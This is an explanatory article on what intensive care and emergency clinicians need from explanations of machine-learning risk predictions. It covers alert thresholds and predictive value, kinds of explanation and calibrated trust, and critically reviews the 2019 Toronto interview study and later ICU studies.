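# What intensive care and emergency clinicians need from explanations of machine-learning predictions before they trust them

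## Risk predictions, explanations and trust in acute care

Hospitals use software to estimate which patients are about to become dangerously ill. These risk tools take data from a patient's record, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and produce a score, ranking or alert that indicates how likely a harmful event is. Many are meant to detect sepsis, a condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Others are meant to predict cardiac arrest or the need for intensive care.

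Doctors and nurses used risk scores long before machine learning. With the older scores, a nurse adds up points for signs such as a fast pulse or low blood pressure, and anyone can check the sum. A machine-learning tool derives its rules from the records of many earlier patients, and those rules are often too many and too entangled for a person to read. The Epic Sepsis Model version 2, which the American company Epic Systems builds into its electronic record software, is a large collection of decision trees. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that Epic counted 731 hospitals using this version in August 2025.

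A doctor may receive a warning about a patient who looks well, from a tool whose workings she cannot inspect. An explanation is information that the tool shows alongside a prediction, covering why the model made it or how far she can rely on it. The explanation she needs depends partly on where she works.

### Two workplaces

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats a small number of patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. Monitors at every bed track heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen around the clock. *A Six-Month Observational Study of Nursing Workload* (Cerela-Boltunova and Millere, 2026) measured about 15.7 hours of nursing per patient per day in 14 Latvian units. With that much attention, staff soon know a great deal about each patient. According to *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* (Gim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), ICU teams can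 generally see that a patient is getting worse, but they cannot reliably pick out which deteriorating patients will go into cardiac arrest in the next several hours.

DeepiCARS, the tool that Gim and colleagues evaluated, is meant to fill that gap and is fairly typical of its type. (Two of the researchers work for VUNO, the South Korean company that makes it.) It scores the risk of cardiac arrest within 12 hours from 0 to 100 and updates the score whenever someone enters a new vital sign or laboratory value, typically about every half hour. The screen shows only the score and its course over time.

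In an emergency department (ED), by contrast, many people arrive without appointments, and staff know little about any of them. Americans make more than 145 million ED visits a year. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) covers three Swedish EDs. The one at a university hospital saw 51,500 patients in a year. Half of them stayed less than three and a half hours, and only one in five was admitted. A nurse usually sorts patients by urgency, which is called triage, using the patient's complaint, a few vital signs and whatever history is available. Chinese triage nurses have three to five minutes for this, according to the 2026 study *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. In *Assessments Under Pressure* (Gorick, McGee and Smith, 2025), a British nurse describes facing a corridor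 full of people who all needed observations and having to pick out the sickest.

Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) describe a typical triage tool in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*. The first author works for the diagnostics company Danaher. The software uses what the nurse records on arrival to estimate the probability that the patient will need critical care, emergency surgery or a hospital bed. It converts these probabilities into a recommended urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The recommendation appears within seconds with a short explanation in plain language, and the nurse can choose a different level. In the three EDs that adopted the tool, the share of visits in the two least urgent levels rose from 24% to 35%.

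Errors by the two tools can affect patients differently. A false alarm from DeepiCARS sends someone to the bed of a patient staff were already watching. If a triage tool ranks a sick person too low and the nurse agrees, that person sits in a waiting room.

### From score to alert

Hospitals usually set the threshold at which a risk score triggers an alert. The Epic sepsis model, for example, scores every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and clinicians see a warning when a score rises above the chosen threshold.

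Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a threshold works. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. For example, a tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% might be used on 1,000 patients, of whom 2% have or will develop sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
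|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| No alert | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The tool catches 16 of the 20 patients with sepsis. It also flags 5% of the other 980, which makes 49 false alerts. Of 65 alerts, then, 16 are correct, or about one in four. That fraction is the positive predictive value, and it is the figure a doctor experiences, because she meets the alerts and not the 931 patients whom the tool rightly passed over. As a formula:

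positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition. If 10% of the same 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same tool would raise 80 true alerts and 45 false ones, so nearly two in three would be correct. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, and a lower threshold raised sensitivity to 90% but cut specificity to 85%, the hospital would find two more of those 20 patients and get 98 more false alerts.

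Real tools perform much like this example. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, 1.8% of the hospital visits that Wong and colleagues analysed involved sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60% of those cases, the Epic model had a specificity of 96% and a positive predictive value of 20%. Across the four American health systems in their study, the positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 26%. The threshold that gave 60% sensitivity varied even more, from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a score of 30 would trigger an alert at the first site but not at the second.

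The positive predictive value also depends on whether one counts hospital stays or hourly scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Epic model running silently at three hospitals around Boston with a threshold of 25. Counted once per hospital stay, 14.5% of flagged patients developed sepsis, or six false alerts for every true one. When each hourly score was judged by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the figure fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly count is closer to what a clinician experiences on shift.

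The positive predictive value of DeepiCARS also depends on which readings are counted. It was 33% at a threshold of 66, but that figure excludes readings taken more than 12 hours before an arrest in patients who later arrested. When Gim and colleagues counted those readings as negatives, it dropped to 13%. A high score a day before an arrest is arguably not a mistake, because it identifies the right patient, though too early to indicate when the arrest will happen.

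Risk tools are often introduced where alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring alerts after too many false or useless ones, is already common. According to figures collected by Gim and colleagues, an ICU bed produces about 187 audible monitor alarms a day, and only 15% of monitor alarms matter clinically. Johansson and colleagues logged 396,011 monitor alarms in three Swedish EDs over two months, with the two larger departments averaging one every 30 seconds. Most were technical, caused for instance by a loose sensor, and one nurse compared the result to "the boy who cried wolf".

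Hospitals often respond by muting repeat alerts for some hours, but this can make the alerts less accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model became worse at ranking patients who will develop sepsis above those who will not. Its score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers suspect that early false alerts silenced later correct ones.

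### Kinds of explanation

Mrs Adler, an invented patient, is 71 and came to the ED this morning with a cough. By two o'clock a sepsis tool gives her a score of 62, in a hospital that alerts at 50. Her doctor finds her sitting up, comfortable and eating. What could the tool show the doctor besides the score?

It could list the inputs that contributed most to the score. This method is called feature importance. The list would show that a breathing rate of 24, a systolic blood pressure of 98 and a raised lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen) increased the score, and that a normal pulse lowered it. A list can also cover all patients, but it then shows which inputs the model relies on in general and doesn't explain Mrs Adler's score.

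A similar-patient explanation would show earlier patients whose age and measurements resembled hers, with their outcomes: of fifty such people, perhaps 14 developed sepsis.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the model to make a different prediction. For example, if Mrs Adler's lactate had been normal, her score would have been 41 and no alert would have appeared. This describes how the model behaves and does not imply that lowering her lactate would make her safer.

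A temporal explanation shows which change over time altered the prediction. For example, a patient's score was 28 when she arrived and rose steeply after noon, as her breathing rate increased from 16 to 24 breaths a minute and her blood pressure fell.

An uncertainty estimate shows the doctor how uncertain a particular prediction is. The 62 might come with a range of 35 to 80, which is wide because one blood test is still missing or because the training records included few people on Mrs Adler's medication. The estimate doesn't explain the prediction, but it helps the doctor decide how much to rely on it.

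A transparent model needs none of these additions, because the doctor can read it directly. A points score might give one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion, with two points as the threshold for action. Mrs Adler scores two, and the doctor can see which two signs were counted and disagree with either.

Most of these kinds appear in the list that *What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) drew from interviews with ten ICU and ED clinicians. When the model is opaque, a second method usually computes the reasons after the model has made its prediction, which is called a post hoc explanation. The triage tool that Levin and colleagues describe works this way. A separate calculation divides the prediction among the inputs, and the software puts the result into words for the nurse. Such an explanation is not guaranteed to match what the model did,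 and a separate technical literature covers how often it fails to.

### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Developers often offer explanations to win clinicians' trust. The usual source for distinguishing trust from reliance is *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people use autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines. *Trust in automation* defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does. In a hospital, trust means a clinician's willingness to depend on a tool, and researchers mostly measure it by asking clinicians. They measure reliance by observing whether decisions follow the tool. Some experiments use weight on advice, which measures how far a person moves from their initial judgement towards the advice,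 from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full adoption).

Trust in a tool does not always determine whether people rely on it. Lee and See name workload and self-confidence among the other factors. A nurse may trust a tool but have no time to look at it. A doctor may think little of an alert but still order the blood test because the hospital's protocol requires one.

More trust is better only if the tool deserves it. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. People who trust a machine beyond its capability misuse it. In one of Lee and See's examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left a faulty navigation system in charge for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Too little trust leads people to neglect a machine that would have helped, as operators in some paper mills did when they rejected automatic controllers. Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate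 trust rather than greater trust. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) take the same view in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, a study of Danish psychologists.

Risk tools pose a further difficulty because they are right about some patients and wrong about others. A doctor who gives each of the 65 alerts a one-in-four chance of being correct has matched her trust to the tool's average performance, but she still cannot tell the 16 correct alerts from the 49 false ones. Calibrated trust that is useful at the bedside is high for correct alerts and low for false ones, so she needs some way to tell them apart. Knowing where a tool is weak helps a little. The Epic model, for instance, probably does better with infections that patients bring in from outside than with those they catch in hospital, so an alert for a new arrival deserves somewhat more trust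 than one for a patient in the third week of a stay.

An explanation might help a doctor tell true alerts from false ones by showing that the model relied on sensible evidence in one case but not in another. It might also make every alert more persuasive, whether true or false. Suppose a doctor who sees only a risk score acts on half of the sepsis alerts, about 8 true ones and 24 false ones. If adding an explanation raises this to three quarters, for true and false alerts alike, she treats about 4 more patients who have sepsis and 12 more who do not. She may well report that she trusts the tool more, but she would probably report the same if the explanation had steered her towards the true alerts and away from the false ones. Clinicians ask for explanations, but their reported trust cannot show whether explanations help them trust the right predictions.

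## The 2019 interviews with intensive care and emergency clinicians

In August 2019, at a conference on machine learning for healthcare, Tonekaboni and colleagues from Toronto presented the first study, as far as they knew, to ask both intensive care and emergency clinicians what explanations they want. Two of the four researchers had already helped to build a model that predicts cardiac arrest in children, and a third, Melissa McCradden, worked in bioethics. The team defined explainability as a set of measurable properties that let clinicians calibrate their trust in a system, and asked clinicians what they would want to see to find out which properties those might be.

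### Ten clinicians and two imagined alarms

The team interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) over three weeks. Six worked in the ICU and four in the ED. Five had completed their residency, the supervised specialist training after medical school, and five were still in it. Each interview took 45 to 60 minutes. The researchers approached clinicians who were easy to reach and already knew about machine-learning tools in medicine. Both departments had experience with early warning systems or other decision tools whose workings staff could not see.

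Neither department had the tools discussed in the interviews. The interviewers first asked clinicians what "explainability" meant to them and what they expected of a model, then described a hypothetical case. In the ICU version, a model in the hospital's record system uses vital signs to estimate how likely a patient is to have a cardiac arrest within the next few minutes. An alarm warns of an imminent arrest that the clinician had not suspected. In the ED version, a model uses triage information to rank arriving patients by urgency and puts a patient who looks generally well in the high-risk group.

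The ICU case was based on a neural network that Tonekaboni, Mazwi and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Cardiac Arrest from Physiological Signals in the Pediatric ICU*, trained on continuous signals from bedside monitors. The ED case was based on a Korean triage score that Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Validation of deep-learning-based triage and acuity score using a large national dataset*, tested on data from 151 emergency departments. The score estimates the risk that a patient will die in hospital, receive critical care or be admitted, using what staff know on arrival, such as age, main complaint and time since symptoms began.

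After the case, the interviewers asked how the clinician would judge whether the alert was valid, how they currently responded to a surprising result from an ordinary alarm or risk score, and what they would want to know about the new system. The interviewers also had a list of questions about particular kinds of explanation, which affects how to interpret the answers.

### Reasons to give to other people

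The clinicians mainly saw explainability as a way to justify their decisions, for instance to patients and colleagues. A doctor who acts on the ICU alarm may call a team to a child who seems stable, and the child's parents and the team will want to know why. Telling them that the score was high explains little, but if she can say that the heart rate has risen for an hour while the blood pressure fell, a colleague can agree or disagree. Three ICU clinicians and one ED clinician described explainability as knowing the variables behind the model's decision.

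Tonekaboni and colleagues concluded that clinicians first understand a prediction and then rationalise it before acting on it. The researchers do not define these steps at length, but the case of Mrs Adler, the comfortable patient with a sepsis score of 62, illustrates them. Her doctor understands the prediction when she knows what a score of 62 means, including how soon the tool expects sepsis and how unusual such a score is. She rationalises it when she finds good reasons for the warning in Mrs Adler's condition, such as the fast breathing and the raised lactate. The clinicians thought that a well-designed display could give them much of the understanding they need, especially when several things compete for their attention. Where the display is not enough, an explanation has to provide the rest.

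Because medicine is complicated, none of the clinicians expected a perfect model, and they found a tool more trustworthy if its makers admitted it was imperfect. They could accept a model that did worse on some patients as long as they knew why, for example because it lacked part of a patient's history.

Justifying a decision is a different task from calibrating trust. An explanation only has to be medically plausible to satisfy a colleague, and the explanation for a false alert can be plausible too. If a sepsis tool points to a fast pulse and a raised lactate, a colleague will probably accept those reasons whether or not the patient turns out to have sepsis, because both findings are real and both are known warning signs. The clinicians also described using explanations to check predictions, and all of them considered it essential to know what drove a prediction when deciding whether to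 order more tests, go back to the bedside or intervene. But the researchers treat justifying and checking as one need, and an explanation could help clinicians justify a decision while doing little to help them check the prediction.

### Five kinds of explanation

ICU and ED clinicians wanted somewhat different things from a tool. Three ICU clinicians, most of them junior, compared a good tool to an experienced colleague who "picks up every sign so well". All four ED clinicians spoke of "a thousand things going on at once" and of incomplete information, and wanted a tool to send them to the right patient at the right time. So an explanation in the ICU is about a patient the staff already know, while in the ED it also has to help them decide whom to see next.

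Feature importance had the broadest support. Clinicians in both settings wanted to compare the model's reasons with their own, especially when the two disagreed. ED clinicians, who have little time, also thought a list of important inputs would help them decide what to examine in the patient. A junior ICU clinician said that a bare number was still usable, but would count for less in a decision than if you "understand exactly what that number means". Clinicians wanted the list both for the individual patient and for the model in general, though Tonekaboni and colleagues note that the patient-level list is harder to produce.

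The clinicians had mixed views on explanations that show similar past patients. They thought earlier cases would be valuable to someone searching for a diagnosis, and some wanted to know what doctors had done for comparable patients and how it had turned out. But the idea did not appeal to them in the ICU and the ED, where they had little time to read. They also doubted that anyone could define "similar". Two patients may reach the same outcome by very different routes, or start out alike and end differently. Fifty earlier patients with the same test results as the current patient might therefore suggest a different risk from fifty whose illness took the same course.

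The clinicians' views on **uncertainty** drew on their experience with existing alerts. They expect an alert to mean that something important has changed in the patient, and many complained of alarm fatigue. An average accuracy figure did not satisfy them, since a model that does well on average can still be badly wrong about one person. They regarded a statement of the model's certainty as a kind of explanation in itself, and suggested that the tool show only predictions with very high certainty. This filter would be a second threshold, with the same trade-off as the first. The patients it missed would probably include many of the unusual ones, for whom the model has the least relevant data.

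Tonekaboni and colleagues separate two sources of uncertainty. The model may have learned too little about patients of a certain type, or the uncertainty may come from the data, because a measurement is noisy or missing or the case is hard for anyone. The difference would matter at the bedside because a doctor can order a missing blood test, but no test will help if the model has seen few children with the same rare heart defect.

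The clinicians who wanted temporal explanations were mainly from the ICU. They wanted to see which change in the patient's state had led to a prediction. This makes sense because a triage nurse usually has only one set of vital signs, which can't show change over time. The researchers found that few existing methods could provide such explanations.

The argument for transparent design was that a model should work as evidence-based medicine does, from recognised signs to a level of risk. Of the two senior clinicians who commented on this, the one from the ICU wanted "the equation to know what the weights are", but added that if this was too much detail it was "just not that helpful". The one from the ED said that if a model departed from the current protocol and nobody knew why, "we are going to be nervous". This second remark is weaker evidence for transparent models than it seems, because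 a good explanation of an opaque model might also give the reason for the departure.

Tonekaboni and colleagues rule out counterfactual explanations and explanations based on similar patients for the ICU, arguing that both overload staff who have very little time to act. They cite a general work on human factors and adverse events for this claim. Their prepared questions do not mention counterfactuals, so it is not clear that any of the ten clinicians rejected counterfactual explanations.

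### Three tests for an explanation

The researchers also proposed three tests that an explanation should pass before anyone relies on it to build trust.

An explanation should suit the task. ICU staff already know why a patient is in the unit, so an explanation that repeats this wastes their attention. A patient's age may strongly affect the model's prediction, but highlighting it is pointless if staff would do the same for a patient of any age. An alert is also pointless if the patient is already on the way to surgery for the problem. Tonekaboni and colleagues think only studies with the intended users can determine whether an explanation is suitable.

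An explanation should be actionable, meaning that it informs what the clinician does next, from visiting the bedside to giving a treatment. Information that helps clinicians understand the model but doesn't change their work is less useful. The explanation should also be short and arrive in time.

Explanations should also be consistent. An explanation should change noticeably when the prediction changes, but it should stay the same when only the model's technical design changes, because it should reflect only differences between patients. If Mrs Adler's score falls from 62 to 41 and the tool shows the same reasons in the same order, it fails the first requirement. If the hospital installs a retrained version that gives her the same 62 as the old one but for different reasons, the tool fails the second.

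The first two tests follow from what the clinicians said. The third comes from technical work on explanation methods, and none of the quotations in the study concerns it. A more serious problem is that an explanation could pass all three and still misdescribe the model. For example, a tool could ignore how the model works and list the patient's most abnormal vital signs next to the score. Doctors would find the list suitable and could act on it. It would change as the patient changed, and it would pass the consistency test because it would be the same for any model. But it would contain no information about how the model reached its prediction. The three tests also don't measure whether clinicians who see the explanation get better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, though the researchers had defined explainability by its power to calibrate trust.

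### A record of being right

Some of what the clinicians said suggests that explanations are less important than the study's title implies. Sensitivity, specificity and similar measures mattered to them when a tool was new, but they kept using it only if it continued to be right about their own patients. All ten wanted to develop "a sense of when it's working and when it's limited", which they would get from using it.

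One senior clinician assumed even less need for explanation, saying that if something is on a computer, "the assumption is that somebody had already figured it out". Tonekaboni and colleagues take the remark to mean that many features of a tool need to be clinically accurate but do not need a long explanation. The remark also describes how people come to trust a tool without checking it. The widely differing thresholds of the Epic sepsis model show that a tool may have been worked out for a different hospital.

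Personal experience is a good guide to a tool that makes many predictions whose outcomes the user soon sees, but a poor guide to one that predicts cardiac arrest. *Machine MD* (Nunnelley, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop at which Anna Goldenberg, senior author on the 2019 study, described the later history of the SickKids model. The hospital's critical care unit has about 100 arrests a year. A model that assessed 30 beds every five minutes would make over three million assessments a year, and the developers expected about 30,000 false positives, an error rate of about 1%. Even if the model caught every arrest, only about one alarm in 300 would be correct, and each bed would produce nearly three false alarms a day.

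The published accuracy of the model gave little hint of this. The 2018 paper reports a score called F1, which combines positive predictive value and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × (positive predictive value × sensitivity) / (positive predictive value + sensitivity)

The model reached an F1 score of 0.83 on test data, where 1 is perfect. With one correct alarm in 300, F1 could not exceed 0.01, even if the model caught every cardiac arrest. The gap probably arose because cardiac arrests were far more common in the test data than on ordinary days in the unit, although alarms may also have been counted differently. The developers feared alarm fatigue, so they widened the tool to score the risk of deterioration in general over a two-hour window.

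Experience with a tool can also mislead clinicians, because they act on what they notice. If staff see a child getting worse and prevent a cardiac arrest, an alarm that warned of the arrest will look false in the records. *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) raises this problem for its own model. Clinicians who keep a mental tally of a tool's hits and misses face the same problem.

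By 2024, McCradden had begun asking whether a good decision needs an explanation of the individual prediction at all, according to the University of Adelaide's *Assessing what makes a reasonable decision with AI* (2024).

### How much ten interviews can carry

Tonekaboni and colleagues call their study exploratory and say their interviewees had reasonable knowledge of machine learning. Some had taken part in research on it. Clinicians with this background are likely to be more patient with a model than their colleagues and more likely to ask for its weights. The interviewees also worked at the hospital where the researchers had developed the cardiac arrest model, which may have made them less willing to criticize it.

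All ten clinicians had completed residency or were in it, so the sample included doctors but no nurses. Yet a triage nurse would be the first to see a ranking, and an ICU nurse would usually be the first to hear the alarm. The interviews don't show what these nurses would need from an explanation.

The contrasts between the ICU and the ED rest on interviews with six ICU clinicians and four ED clinicians. Three of the ICU clinicians and one of the ED clinicians mentioned the variables behind a decision. If the department made no difference, and those four were a random draw from the ten, one or none of them would come from the ED 45% of the time. Counts this small cannot establish a difference between the settings, and the researchers do not claim one.

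The two groups also answered questions about different tools, a problem that a larger sample would not have solved. The ICU clinicians heard about a cardiac arrest due within minutes, and the ED clinicians heard about a ranking. The researchers report that ICU staff have no time to look at similar patients, but the reason may be the imagined emergency rather than the unit. DeepiCARS, described earlier, warns of arrests up to 12 hours ahead, and an ICU doctor with that much notice might well look at a few earlier cases. To separate the effect of the department from that of the tool, the interviewers would have had to describe the same tool to both groups.

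The prepared questions were also uneven. Tonekaboni and colleagues took the kinds of explanation from the technical literature, and their questions described only some of them.

| Kind of explanation | Prepared questions about it |
|---|---|
| Feature importance | Two: whether it would help to see what influenced the model most, and whether the top measurements are useful |
| Similar patients | One, with follow-ups on what counts as similar |
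| Uncertainty | One: whether the model's confidence in a prediction would change the clinician's reaction |
| Temporal | None of its own, though one question mentions the patient's history |
| Transparent design | None |
| Counterfactual | None |

At the end, the interviewer went through the options that had come up and asked which would be most useful and actionable. The broad support for feature importance therefore came partly from people who only had to agree with an option described to them. Four of the ten mentioned the model's variables when discussing what explainability meant, but by the end all ten considered it essential to know them. Interest in transparent models is better evidence in one respect, since no question on the list would have prompted it.

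A 2025 survey, *Expectations of Intensive Care Physicians Regarding an AI-Based Decision Support System*, asked 171 ICU physicians about a planned tool that would help them decide when to take a patient off continuous dialysis. Of these, 163 agreed that it was important to understand the criteria behind a prediction, and 128 wanted a percentage of certainty. The survey shows that the wish for reasons extends far beyond one hospital in Toronto. But the physicians could agree without giving anything up, so their answers are weak evidence of how much they would sacrifice, for example in accuracy or time, to get what they want.

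Clinicians raise other concerns when asked more open questions. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2025) deliberately began with general requirements and left particular tools for later. Its interviewees worried about how tools would fit into their work and affect their relations with patients, and the paper concluded that training clinicians in AI was crucial. The comparison is loose, because the 11 interviewees worked in the Netherlands in fields such as general practice, radiology and surgery, and the study does not list intensive care or emergency medicine among those fields.

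Tonekaboni and colleagues defend the small number of interviews by saying that they reached saturation, the point at which further interviews bring nothing new on the main theme. They say this generally happens after about ten interviews, citing *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation* (Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi, 2017). That study re-examined 25 interviews and found that nine were enough to identify the range of issues people raised, but that 16 to 24 were needed to understand those issues fully. By this measure, ten interviews can produce a list of topics but cannot show how the topics relate or why they matter to people. If the ICU and the ED differ as much as Tonekaboni and colleagues suppose, neither group, with six and four interviews, was large enough even to produce the list.

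The claim looks even more optimistic in light of *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, which re-examined five interview studies and found that it took between 15 and 23 interviews to reach 90% of the topics eventually recorded. The last few topics often appeared in the final interviews, even in a study with 70 interviews. Ten interviews may also stop producing new answers early because they all use the same list of questions.

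### Asking about tools that do not exist

Tonekaboni and colleagues deliberately interviewed clinicians before a tool existed, so that the answers could influence its design. Some evidence that people can judge a system's usefulness in advance comes from two workplace field experiments in *Toward preprototype user acceptance testing of new information systems* (Davis and Venkatesh, 2004). People who had only received information about a system judged its usefulness much as people who had used it did, and their judgements helped to predict how much they used it up to six months later. Developers therefore have reason to listen when ICU doctors say they would have no use for a certain kind of explanation.

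Intention only loosely predicts use, though. An earlier study, *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, measured how far 107 people intended to use a system after a one-hour introduction. The correlation with their actual use 14 weeks later was 0.35, so intention accounted for about 12% of the differences in use. Both studies also examine whether people choose to use a system. A hospital alarm sounds whether or not staff want it, and the harder question is whether they follow it when they should.

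The imagined cases could not answer that question. Neither included how often the tool had been right before, although the clinicians said its record would decide whether they kept using it. An alarm that is right once in 300 times calls for a different response, and probably a different explanation, than one that is right half the time. Neither case included an outcome, so nobody could tell whether a clinician who found the reasons convincing was right to.

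In both cases, the tool also rates the patient's risk higher than the clinician does. Neither case includes the opposite disagreement, in which a patient looks ill to the nurse but the tool gives a low score, and this is more dangerous in triage. An explanation that helps the nurse overrule the tool might be quite different from one that persuades a doctor to take an alarm seriously. For example, it might have to show what information about the patient the tool was missing.

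The same hospital later planned a trial that would come closer to measuring reliance. SickKids' *Predicting Cardiopulmonary Arrest In Critically Ill Children* describes a silent trial of its cardiac arrest model, in which the model ran on live data without influencing care. The 2022 protocol by Tonekaboni and colleagues covers six months in a 42-bed ICU and uses the version of the model that scores deterioration. Medical trainees go to a patient's bed, scan a code and enter their own estimate of the risk before they see the model's. The model's estimate appears as a trend over time because earlier design work had found that clinicians get more from a trend than from a single value. If the trainees disagree with the latest value, they correct it and write down why.

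Each trainee estimates a child's risk before and after seeing the model's estimate, so the team can measure how much the model changes the trainees' estimates. The team can also use the written comments to find complications the model tends to miss. But the trainees are not responsible for the patients they assess, so the trial can't show whether a trainee who changed her estimate would have treated the child differently.

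## Later interviews with intensive care staff

Since the Toronto interviews, most researchers who have questioned intensive care staff have shown them a screen instead of describing an imaginary alarm. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2025), about a project outside intensive care, suggests why this may help. The project's developers had built a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from video. When they first asked clinicians which explanations would make them trust it, the clinicians were "not able to articulate that". They struggled to think about AI in the abstract and, with real patients on their minds, saw the exercise as an interruption. One way forward was to try the system in the clinic and note which questions the clinicians started to ask.

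The ICU studies are small, with seven to 21 people in each study's interviews or group discussions. They also cover different tools, which predict anything from a stroke-like complication to death. This variety makes the studies harder to compare, but an answer that comes up in studies of several tools is less likely to be a reaction to one of them.

### Two sets of reasons for one alert

Post hoc explanation methods often give different reasons for the same prediction. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026), seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian ICUs saw examples of this. Half of the 14 had more than 20 years' experience, and only three had less than ten. None reported using an AI-based decision tool, and three still charted patients' observations on paper.

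The researchers showed the staff a prototype of a tool that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient will set off the hospital's early warning score. The prototype displayed two real cases and listed, for each patient, the three factors that contributed most to the prediction according to each of two explanation methods. In one case, one method ranked the vital sign that had triggered the alarm first, and the other left it out. In the other case, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

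The conflict troubled few of the participants. Three remarked that different evidence can lead to the same clinical decision. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, among them a senior nurse who would take a warning seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because finding the cause is the staff's job anyway. Trust depended more on other things. Twelve of the 14 tied it to agreement between the tool and their own reasoning, and 11 to repeated good performance. (Rahman and colleagues counted everyone who raised a point at least once, so the other participants did not necessarily disagree.)

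Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and for clinicians with little experience, and that the tool's track record gradually takes the place of explanations. This fits what the Toronto clinicians said about keeping a tool only if it kept being right. But the Australian interviews are weaker evidence for a change over time than the conclusion suggests. The researchers interviewed each person once, about a tool nobody had used, and they took the distinction between early and later trust from an existing model and fitted the answers to it.

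A larger problem is that every prediction shown was correct. The researchers chose such cases to see whether people would dismiss a correct prediction because of a poor explanation. They found that clinicians tolerate conflicting reasons as long as the alert is right. At the bedside, nobody knows whether an alert is right until hours later, and most alerts may be false, as they were with the Epic sepsis model. The study cannot show whether staff would notice odd reasons given for a false alert, or be persuaded by sensible-looking ones. Rahman and colleagues call for research on predictions that are plausible but conflict with what the clinician expects.

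The researchers judged each explanation by comparing its list of factors with the vital sign that had triggered the alarm. An explanation could meet this standard, or pass the three tests proposed in Toronto, and still misdescribe the model. One senior doctor preferred the reasons from one method because "it fits with my ground truth", which concerns whether the reasons suit the patient, not whether they describe the model.

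### What developers and clinicians mean by an explanation

This difference between describing the model and suiting the patient caused trouble in a 12-bed neurological ICU in Zurich. *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals* (Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues, 2023) reports a study that followed the design of a tool there for over a year. The tool is for patients who have bled around the brain from a burst aneurysm. It estimates their risk over the next 48 hours of delayed cerebral ischaemia, a complication in which part of the brain loses its blood supply. The researchers surveyed 95 doctors and nurses at the start, held a focus group with three clinicians and three developers, and conducted 11 interviews, in seven of which clinicians commented aloud on a prototype.

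The prototype combined two models. One used facts known on admission, such as age and standard scales for the severity of the bleeding, and the other used laboratory values that change from day to day. A bar chart showed how much each admission fact had contributed to the predicted risk, and a heat map showed how much each laboratory value had contributed at each moment. Both displays used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs.

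The developers believed that clinicians "must be able to understand what the model is doing". A senior physician found the bar chart made sense but had no use for the heat map, adding "I am not a mathematician". This physician wanted to know whether the score made sense clinically. If the tool had shown a high risk on 30 November, the physician wanted to know whether the team had done a scan that day and whether the patient had gone on to develop the complication. The physician also wanted to know whether the risk would go down if the team gave a drug to lower the pressure in the skull.

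The question about 30 November is a request for the tool's record with this patient, which a list of inputs cannot provide. The question about the drug is a request for a counterfactual explanation, which Tonekaboni and colleagues ruled out for intensive care. It would also be dangerous for this tool to answer, because the model had learned only which values tend to occur with the complication, and the researchers warned that users might mistake a lower score for a lower risk.

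Clinicians also trusted the tool only where it drew on established medical knowledge. A junior doctor accepted the severity scales because their link with the complication is well known, but was suspicious when a high white blood cell count raised the score, saying "maybe it could just be a random correlation". The suspicion was reasonable, because the developers had trained the models on 143 patients and the combined model scored 0.75 at ranking patients by risk, where chance would score 0.5. Another senior physician had similar doubts about creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, but asked, "what if the machine was indeed correct?" In that case doctors would have found a new warning sign, as the developers hoped machine learning would help them do.

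At the start of the project, the clinicians and developers agreed that explainability was important. Their disagreement appeared only when the clinicians had to use the prototype's explanations. Feature importance had the broadest support in Toronto, but the Zurich interviews suggest that its value depends on whether clinicians already know what each input means for the patient.

### What the number leaves out

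Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020) got a more favourable response to the same technique in *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*. In three group sessions in 2019, they showed 21 nurses and doctors from a paediatric ICU in Pittsburgh five prototype displays explaining a model that estimates a child's risk of dying in hospital. Participants found the charts of contributing factors useful for judging whether a prediction was credible. But they relied heavily on the information around the charts, and most of their suggestions were about adding more of it.

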